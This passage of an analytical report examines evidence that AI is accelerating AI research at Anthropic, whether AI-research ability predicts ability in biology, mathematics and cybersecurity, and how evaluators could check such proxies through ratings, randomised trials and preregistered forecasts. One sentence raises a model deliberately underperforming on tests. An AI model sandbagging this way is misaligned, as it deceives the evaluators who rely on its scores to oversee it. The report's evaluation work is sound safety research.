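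Anthropic also designs most of the benchmarks in its index. Its researchers see the results all the time, so they may improve its models at whatever the benchmarks measure, even if they never train on the questions. As before, this raises the slope ratio only if it has become more common.

Comparing the AECI with Epoch AI's index would be a partial check. The scales differ, but if each score on one corresponds to a fixed score on the other, both should show a similar slope ratio for the same models. However, Epoch AI can't test Anthropic's unreleased models, which provide much of the evidence for acceleration. An outside evaluator would need to run its own secret tests on those models.

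Scores can also rise because agents spend more on each task. METR had Anthropic's figures for this spending, so it could take this into account, but outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

### Earlier estimates and other companies

Estimates of how much AI accelerates research rose during 2026, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| When | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
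| Early 2026 | About 1.4, then about 1.6 | Speed of research engineering at leading companies |
| April | "Well short of" 2 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview |
| August | Less than 2 | Anthropic's research compared with its speed without AI |
| September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Before METR's report | About 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
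| November | 1.9 | METR's slope ratio, including unreleased models |

The first row comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its figure of 1.6 covers only engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller. The August figure comes from Anthropic's Risk Report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

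METR had data on models that the system card left out, so the estimate for the same past year could rise from 1.7 to 1.9 even if research didn't speed up between the two documents. Forecasters were still surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Other companies would be a useful comparison, because AI should speed up their research too. OpenAI's trend is 16.4 index points a year, about 17% higher than the roughly 14 that Epoch AI finds for the best models in the industry. This difference isn't an estimate of acceleration, because it compares OpenAI with the industry rather than with its own past. For an estimate comparable with METR's, OpenAI would have to publish its rates before and after a given date, with its unreleased models included.

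Epoch AI's index did show an earlier acceleration in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Coding agents could hardly have caused it, because they were not yet capable enough to help researchers much. Reasoning models are a better explanation. So AI progress can almost double in speed without AI doing the research, which is a good reason to want more evidence for METR's 80%.

Industry totals can also accelerate when no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue, which some people use as a sign of AI's usefulness. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster without either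 company needing to grow faster.

An index of the industry's best models could behave the same way if a fast-improving company overtook a slower one. METR's study avoids this problem because it covers only one company, but this also means its result may not apply to the rest of the industry.

### Whether acceleration feeds on itself

A doubling would be much more worrying if it led to another doubling. That would happen only if better models sped up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slowed it down.

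Suppose a company takes 12 months to make its algorithms twice as efficient. If the resulting models make research 1.3 times as fast and the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work, that doubling will take 12 × 1.2/1.3, or about 11 months. If the same factors apply again, the one after that will take about 10. If the models instead make research only 1.1 times as fast each time, the next doubling will take about 13 months, and progress will slow down even though AI contributes more each time.

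Evaluators can't tell from a single estimate of how much AI helps whether a company has reached the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model. They also need to know how quickly improvements are getting harder to find and how much more each new generation of models speeds up the work.

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It found no evidence that any of them would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months, and saw no strong diminishing returns. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of the limits from the public version.

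Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's published numbers don't support so precise a forecast, because a slope ratio of 1.9 fits both a single change to a faster steady rate and the early part of a curve that keeps getting steeper. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which suggests a steepening curve. More data would help distinguish the two, as would Epoch AI's method of testing which curve best predicts new results.

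### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is largely due to automation. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seems to have been crossed already.

METR's main judgement supports her. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before, thinks AI caused most of the increase, and sees a significant risk of further acceleration. This is roughly what the policy describes. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, and a company progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, with no obvious limits ahead, might well expect to reach double.

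However, the policy's two comparisons can give different results. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2 even relative to the average rate in its own base period, and the ratio would be lower if measured against Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, which may have been higher than that average. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the current rate is only about 1.6 times what Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. With the same 80% share, this ratio would reach 2 if total acceleration were about 2.7, near the top of METR's confidence interval.

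The probability that progress has at least doubled in speed depends heavily on the comparison. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with METR's 2.8 as its upper limit, there is about a 40% chance that progress is at least twice as fast as in the base period. Under the same assumption, there is only about a 4% chance that it is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI, if the figure of 80% is exactly right. That figure is very uncertain, so the second probability is probably higher.

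The policy also refers to AI's overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. The overall speedup could be well below twofold if abilities on messier tasks have improved more slowly than before, or above twofold if real-world effects have grown faster than the index.

The published evidence makes Cotra's conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it. METR's wider range runs from 1.3 to 3, so it isn't yet clear whether the ratio is above or below the threshold of 2. Anthropic could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before it acts. For a serious danger, a one-in-four chance might be enough, because responding late would probably do more harm than an unnecessary review.

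In August, Anthropic said its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is compatible with METR's later figures, which imply it was about 1.6 times as fast. But on the same day as its main report, METR published a review of the August assessment, for which it saw both the public version and a private one. According to NDTV, the review found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which could be true even if the research was less than twice as fast.

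McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on Anthropic's progress, which is meant to cover new safety and security measures and where the company stands relative to its policy.

When METR published its findings, Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale later in November that could be the largest ever. A company that files for such a sale in the United States has to describe the main risks to investors and can be liable for misleading statements, so its claims about acceleration in the filing carry more legal weight than a post by one of its founders. But investors want to know whether faster research will bring profits or new regulation, while safety evaluators applying the threshold need to know how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI and how it estimated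 this.

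## Does ability in AI research predict research ability in other fields?

Safety policies that use AI research as a stand-in for other fields assume that a model good at one kind of research tends to be good at others. The main evidence is that models' scores on very different tests rise together. The main reasons for doubt are that AI research suits AI systems unusually well and that some abilities have already advanced much further than others.

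### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain many measured ones. The analyst starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculates how strongly each pair of columns correlates, and looks for factors that would produce those correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. If every benchmark has a high loading on the same factor, one number per model summarises most of the table. Charles Spearman used this kind of reasoning in 1904, when he proposed that general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

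Principal component analysis is a related method. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If *n* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, this first component accounts for

share of variation = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

For ten uncorrelated benchmarks, the share is 10%. If every pair correlates at 0.73, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.73)/10, or about 76%.

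A correlation of 0.73 is realistic. Epoch AI found that figure for the typical pair of benchmarks in its database, based on how each benchmark ranks the models. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed about as well as benchmarks from the same category. (The two medians are 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch AI is inconsistent about which is which.)

Several studies have found a dominant factor or component in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the first component accounted for 79% among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure of about half, based on data with many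 missing scores that Epoch AI had to estimate.

Zhu's study is especially relevant because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate professional work or tasks that require software tools. Zhu predicted scores on each of these four from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors together explained 81%.

That relationship is close, but it can still leave doubt about whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The typical error of the simple average was about 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose danger begins one standard deviation above the average model, and the other tests suggest that a model is half a standard deviation above average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 15% chance of being over the threshold.

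### Why growth over time inflates the correlations

Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well because both increase with age, not because bigger feet help a child to read.

Scores on two AI benchmarks can also correlate simply because newer models do better on both. Suppose companies improve their models' coding and chemistry through completely separate efforts. If release date accounts for 75% of the variation in each score and the remaining variation is unrelated, the two scores will correlate at 0.75, even though skill at coding does not improve skill at chemistry.

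Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Its data on METR's time horizon, for example, run from a 2019 model to one from late 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts and repeating the analysis. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing its effect reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes genuine improvement in newer models. Still, the result suggests that a sizeable common factor remains among models of similar age.

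*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed each period separately and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. This might mean that models have become more specialised. But the later group contained only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores could easily produce a large first component.

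Even a common factor that doesn't depend on time could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer that improves it makes its model better at all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

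Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view. The second component in its analysis separates models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. The highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, also acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities.

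If ability in AI research predicts ability in other fields only because companies invest in all of them, the proxy works only while they keep doing so. A company that hoped to start recursive self-improvement would have a strong reason to concentrate on AI research instead. Evaluators who relied on its model's AI research results would then overestimate the model's ability in other fields and get a false alarm.

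Correlation also doesn't show how good a model is in absolute terms. If three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% on tests of AI research and 2%, 4% and 6% on tests of laboratory research, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the third model is still nearly useless in a laboratory.

### Time horizons vary between fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields directly by estimating models' 50% time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks with only overall scores published, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, so the estimates are rough.

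In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, science questions and competition mathematics, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

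These figures are now old, but they illustrate two kinds of gap. If a field is 50 times behind software and its horizon doubles every four months, it needs about 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years, to reach software's current level. Strong results in software would give about two years' warning. But if the field's horizon grows more slowly than software's, the gap keeps widening. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that grows as slowly as Tesla's grows only 2.3-fold. The time between strong results in software and similar results in the slower field would therefore keep increasing.

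One weak skill can also hold models back across a field. One computer-use benchmark's designers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a developer fixed such a weakness, the gap could close much faster than the earlier trend suggested.

METR had no data on laboratory work. Apart from driving, its comparison also relied on benchmarks that take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks. AI ability may therefore vary more between real jobs than between these benchmarks. In its guidance on time horizons, METR expects the horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

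### Feedback and tacit knowledge

For an AI system, AI research has several advantages that most other sciences lack. The work takes place on computers, many experiments give a result within hours, and models can learn from huge amounts of public code and technical writing. AI developers also work in the field themselves, so they can recognise good work and turn the problems they meet every day into training exercises.

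The speed of feedback matters especially when each experiment depends on the last. A model can run 100 two-hour AI experiments in succession in just over eight days, while 100 week-long cell biology experiments would take almost two years. Running many at once helps only if the model can design them without waiting for earlier results. Slow feedback delays human biologists too, but it also gives a model much less practice.

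Laboratory science also depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that people find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced biologist can tell whether cells are healthy by looking at the culture. Models learn mainly from what people have written down, so we might expect them to be weak in this area.

However, models can learn some of this knowledge from text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on 52 laboratory procedures that scientists wrote out from their own experience. Each comes with three questions describing an experiment that went wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered 48% correctly, while the 80th percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates was 36%. But the questions give the model a written description of the failure, whereas in a real laboratory somebody first has to notice what went wrong.

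More realistic tests also produce lower scores. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder version of LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6. Models must give open-ended answers and find information or work with files. The accuracy of the models it compares fell by 26% to 46% relative to the old version. Part of this drop may be because models could guess the answers to the old version's multiple-choice questions.

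One reply to all these doubts is that a model could do the thinking and tell a person what to do at the bench. Ability in AI research would then be a better guide to ability in biology research than the physical differences between the fields suggest, provided that a lack of good judgement usually limits progress.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models could guide people through laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

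The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

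AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. It was less useful for assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows practical skills better than text does.

People who relied on models' strong results in biology benchmarks would probably have overestimated how much these models helped novices, and so raised a false alarm. But the trial used models from mid-2025, some of which were replaced before it ended, so it doesn't show how much help the far stronger models of late 2026 would give. Novices may also fail to notice wrong advice that an expert would reject.

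The trial is also only indirect evidence on whether ability in AI research predicts ability in biology. It measured how much models helped novices, not whether a model could do biological research by itself, and it didn't compare the models' results with their ability in AI research. Its clearest lesson is that even within biology, performance on written tests can be a poor guide to results in the lab.

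### Mathematics ahead of everyday research

Mathematics points to the opposite error. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, and that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

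In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and people still supplied nearly all the main ideas for its new models. An evaluator who concluded from this that the models couldn't produce original research in any field would have missed their ability in mathematics.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because success means different things in the two kinds of evidence. If a model attempts 500 open problems and solves ten, its success rate is only 2%, but it has produced ten publishable results. The failures do little harm as long as mathematicians can recognise the correct proofs. But an agent that fixed only 2% of the faults in a company's software would be useless to the engineers who depend on it.

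In mathematics, agents also avoid some of the obstacles they face inside a company. An open problem usually has a precise statement, and a model can work on it without context such as why a colleague changed a piece of code. So a model's mathematical ability can be ahead of its ability in AI research, even though both kinds of work are done on computers.

### Cyber ability ahead of AI research

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI places a model at this level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In one supervised trial, Astra found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack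 within 29 hours. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official version, which had additional protections.

In AI research, Astra scored 78% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to fix. It did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored below the threshold that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability, one level below Critical. OpenAI expects that debugging skill may be an early sign of growing research ability. Astra's debugging score was still below that threshold when its cyber ability had already reached Critical, the highest level.

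This order depends partly on where OpenAI drew the lines. Critical in one field needn't be as hard to reach as Critical, or even High, in another. Comparing the two models on the same tests avoids this problem:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: breaking into software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
| Cyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 challenges |
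| Computational biology: reproducing published AI models | 69% of published performance | 83% of published performance |
| Biology: predicting how well variants of a gene-carrying virus form | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology: predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Biology: predicting which cells coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |

The scores use different scales, so they can only be compared within a row. Where the table gives a range, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

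Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyber tasks, somewhat better at rebuilding AI models for biology, and hardly better on two of the three tests that involve predicting laboratory results. Astra scored below the levels that OpenAI uses as signs of Critical ability in biology on all three prediction tests. OpenAI set those levels provisionally, with the help of a survey of 14 experts. The lack of progress may partly reflect limits in the data, since nobody knows how accurately a perfect analyst could predict the results.

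Astra's debugging score would not have revealed its dangerous cyber ability, which OpenAI found because it tests cyber ability separately. Anyone who judged Astra's progress in biology by its cyber ability would have overestimated that progress.

### Where AI research is a reasonable guide

Ability in AI research most plausibly predicts ability in other work that is done on computers and gives quick, reliable feedback, such as much of software engineering, data analysis and simulation. Another example is building AI models for other sciences, which is itself a form of AI research. Because these areas involve similar skills and working conditions, a large improvement in one is likely to show up in the others.

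Mathematics and cybersecurity share many of these conditions, but a poor result in AI research doesn't rule out dangerous ability in either field. Both need their own tests because models can succeed in them without the background knowledge and coordination that a researcher at an AI company needs. Testing is urgent in cybersecurity because an attacker may need only one success among many failed attempts.

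Laboratory biology and chemistry need separate tests for a different reason. If strong results in AI research are used as a warning that AI will soon automate these fields, the warning will probably come too early. How early depends on how much of the work is physical and how quickly experiments give results. Weak results in AI research also don't show that a model can't help someone misuse existing knowledge, since that requires no original research.

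The other example fields in Anthropic's policy also mix computational and physical work. In energy, a model might quickly learn to simulate a new battery but have to wait months to learn how the real one ages. In robotics, it could practise in simulation but would still need to find out whether a robot can grip a wet glass. Weapons development can involve anything from software to explosives. Ability in AI research is a reasonable guide to the computational part of these fields, but evaluators need other evidence for the rest.

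Anthropic argued in February that a model far from automating AI research must also be far from automating other key fields. This argument is stronger for fields that depend on slow physical experiments than for fields where a model can work entirely on a computer and needs to succeed only occasionally.

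## How could the proxies be checked against direct tests?

The most obvious way to check a proxy is to compare it with direct tests of the same models. If the two disagree, the proxy isn't always bad, because AI's role in research can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Evaluators need to know those reasons before they can interpret the comparison.

### Why role and capability diverge

AI's role in research often lags behind its capability. When a company gets a better model, its staff need time to learn what they can trust it with. The company may also restrict access, as OpenAI did when it confined Astra to its more secure research systems. AI's role can also shrink while the model stays as capable as before, because a pause in training removes some of the work that AI was leading. If AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 monthly tasks, and a pause removes 15 tasks of which AI led 10,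 its share falls from 26% to 16 out of 85, or 19%.

AI's role can also overstate its capability. Managers may tell staff to use AI whether or not it helps, and a company with plenty of computing power can make up for an unreliable model by running it many times. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and software can recognise a success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). The model could therefore lead the task at a company that can run it ten times, but not at one that can run it only once.

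A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, and its everyday work would then be better evidence of its ability than its score.

A model's role in AI research is specific to the organisation using it. If someone steals the model, or the developer releases it openly, the new users may face none of the developer's restrictions. They may also lack the chips, software and experienced staff that made the model useful to the developer. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time it crosses its threshold for automated research. The value of that protection depends on what a thief could do with the model, and the model's share of the work at Anthropic doesn't measure that.

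| Situation | Role compared with capability | Likely error if evaluators rely on role |
|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt a new model slowly | Too low | Miss |
| The company restricts access | Too low | Miss |
| The company pauses training | Too low | Miss |
| Managers tell staff to use AI | Too high | False alarm |
| Computing power is plentiful | Too high for users with less of it | False alarm |
| Another group obtains the model | Unknown | Either |

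### What companies choose to report

In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress at the company had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was true but could mislead, because few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

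Anthropic has since changed its answer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes an early November filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but hadn't announced what it would do in response.

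Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their AI can do, so evaluators can't correct for incentives by always adjusting in one direction. Chan and colleagues point out that individual researchers may also understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their own reputations. Outsiders will miss dangerous models if the net effect is understatement, and get false alarms if it is exaggeration.

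### Measuring something nobody can observe directly

Psychologists have long had to measure qualities they can't observe, such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered how to check a test when no single observation can settle whether it is right. They proposed setting out a theory of how the hidden quality relates to things people can observe, then checking as many of the theory's predictions as possible. They called these relationships a nomological network.

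The theory behind using AI's role in research as a proxy is that companies give models more work because the models have become more capable. If so, AI's role should grow after test scores rise, and in the same kinds of work. People who examine the same work should agree about who led it. Staff who receive a better model should hand over more work and finish it sooner, and the pattern should appear at more than one company.

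When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow for three explanations: the measure doesn't track the quality, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the theory. One failed prediction is rarely enough to tell which is right, but several different studies can narrow down the possibilities.

Benchmarks themselves seldom get this much scrutiny. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only about 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models.

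### Checking whether role follows test scores

In the most direct study, an evaluator would write research tasks, keep them secret, and run each new model on them as soon as the company has it. Every month, the company would report AI's share of each kind of work. The scores should rise before the share does.

Both quantities have been rising, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Comparing different kinds of work helps, because a new model might be much better than the old one at finding faults but hardly better at designing experiments.

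| | Finding faults | Designing experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, old model to new | 40% to 70% | 30% to 31% |
| AI-led share, if capability drives role | 20% to 40% | 5% to 6% |
| AI-led share, if a management order drives role | 20% to 35% | 5% to 20% |

In the last row, AI's share rises by 15 percentage points in both kinds of work, although the model has improved at only one of them. An evaluator who saw that pattern should suspect a cause other than capability.

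Timing already provides some evidence. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up in October 2025, which Rodriguez notes is about when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But this is a single coincidence at a company that was also changing many other things.

The main weakness of the design is that a company produces only a few important models a year. Nobody knows how long AI's role in research should take to catch up with its capability. An evaluator who tries delays of one, two, three and six months will probably find one that fits, so the evaluator should choose the delay beforehand. Keeping the tasks secret is also difficult, because running an unreleased model usually means sending the tasks through its developer's computers.

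Evaluators also need to know what the scores mean in practice. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes research into how success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems taken from public projects, translates into usefulness in real work.

### Having different people rate the same work

Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of its research depends on ratings by Claude. To check them, evaluators could give the same 200 tasks to Claude, to Anthropic's staff and to outside researchers, none of whom would see the others' answers. The results for Claude and the outsiders might look like this:

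| | Outsiders: AI led | Outsiders: AI did not lead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: AI led | 32 | 20 |
| Claude: AI did not lead | 8 | 140 |

They agree on 172 tasks, or 86%. That sounds high, but AI led few of the tasks, so even careless raters would often agree. If both handed out the same numbers of ratings at random, they would still agree on (0.26 × 0.20) + (0.74 × 0.80) = 64% of tasks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

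kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The disagreements lean toward Claude giving AI more credit than the outsiders do. Claude rates AI as leading 52 tasks and the outsiders rate it as leading 40, so the share of tasks led by AI would be 26% by Claude's ratings and 20% by theirs.

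If the automation levels are clearly defined, kappa should be high for every pair of raters. A low value would mean the definitions need work before anyone uses the percentage. Including both staff and outsiders makes it easier to see which group's ratings differ from the rest.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they all work from the same incomplete records. An observer could spend a week with a few researchers and note the work that doesn't appear in the records. This would be intrusive, and people may behave differently when watched, but a small sample might be enough to show whether much of the work is missing.

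### Randomising who gets which model

An experiment can establish why AI's role changed, which comparing records can't do. The company would randomly assign teams to keep an older model or receive a newer one, with the same rules and computing power for both groups. If the newer model does better in direct tests, the teams that have it should hand over more work to it and finish their projects sooner. If they hand over more work but don't finish sooner, the size of AI's role would overstate what the model contributes.

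METR's 2025 trial shows why randomising is worth the effort. AI tools slowed software developers down, although every group asked for a forecast had predicted a speedup. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, economists predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. By late 2025, METR was running a larger version with around 40 developers instead of 16.

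A trial inside an AI company would need many projects, because research projects vary so much in length. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is approximately

projects per group = 15.7 × (*σ* / ln *r*)²

where *r* is the speed-up and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of project time. With *σ* = 0.8, about two thirds of projects take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one. Detecting a speed-up of 1.3 would then take about 146 projects in each group, but detecting a doubling would take only about 21. A company could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether a new model has a dramatic effect, though not whether it has a modest one.

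Teams also share code, so a group with the older model may benefit from tools that the newer model wrote for another team. This would make the difference look smaller than it is. Few companies would want to keep their best model from half their researchers for long, but they could introduce each new model to teams in a random order over six weeks and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Companies often introduce software gradually already, so a random order would add little delay. Six weeks may be too short to see the effect on long projects.

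### Making predictions before the results are in

Someone who already knows a model's test scores can usually find a way to reconcile them with its role in AI research. To prevent this, evaluators could use the proxies to predict a new model's scores and file the predictions with an outside body before testing starts. Each prediction would include a range, and ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time should do so for about nine models out of ten.

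The proxy should also predict test scores better than a forecast that ignores it. AI models improve fairly steadily, so extending a line through past scores may work quite well. If predictions based on AI's role in research miss by six percentage points on average, and the line does too, the proxy hasn't improved the forecast.

Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold would not qualify as this kind of prediction. It has no date or probability, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

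Predictions can also show in advance which tests are worth running. In METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then said what their estimates would be if certain test results came in.

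Forecasters would have learned little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long engineering problems, because many already expected models to reach that level by 2027. If AI outdid human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of rapid acceleration would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, from 20% to 20.5%. An individual forecaster who made the first change would be treating the result as about 2.5 times as likely if rapid acceleration is coming as if it isn't, while one who made the second would be treating it as almost no evidence.

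With so few participants, a few different answers could shift these medians, and METR calls them only suggestive. The method is still useful because it can show when everyone already expects a model to pass a test. A pass would then change nobody's mind, and the money might be better spent on a harder test.

### Repeating the measure at another company

A proxy that works at Anthropic might reflect Anthropic's habits. To check, the same evaluators could rate work at a second company over the same months, using the same task list and definitions. If AI's role in research tracks its capability, the company whose models do better in direct tests should usually give them more of the work, after adjusting for differences in access rules and computing power.

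In February and March 2026, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined the risk that agents might act against their developers' wishes, so it doesn't provide evidence about research ability, but it shows that rival companies will accept the same outside assessor.

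Data from a second company can also change how evaluators interpret the first company's results. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with Anthropic's own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was catching up, the acceleration would be less alarming, because that source of it would end once Anthropic caught up.

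Such a comparison could not be precise, because there are only a handful of frontier companies. A more precise version would compare the same model in two organisations. For example, a university laboratory could use a publicly available Claude model and measure its share of the work with Anthropic's task definitions. If the model led 26% of the work at Anthropic and 10% at the university, and the two did similar research, much of the difference would come from the organisations. This design would also be the most relevant to open or stolen models, because it shows what people outside the developer can get out of them.

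### What twenty models can show

Even if evaluators knew which models were dangerous, they would have few of them to learn from. For example, if 4 of 20 models were over a threshold for dangerous research ability, the proxy might flag 3 of those 4, along with 2 harmless models.

| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 | 5 |
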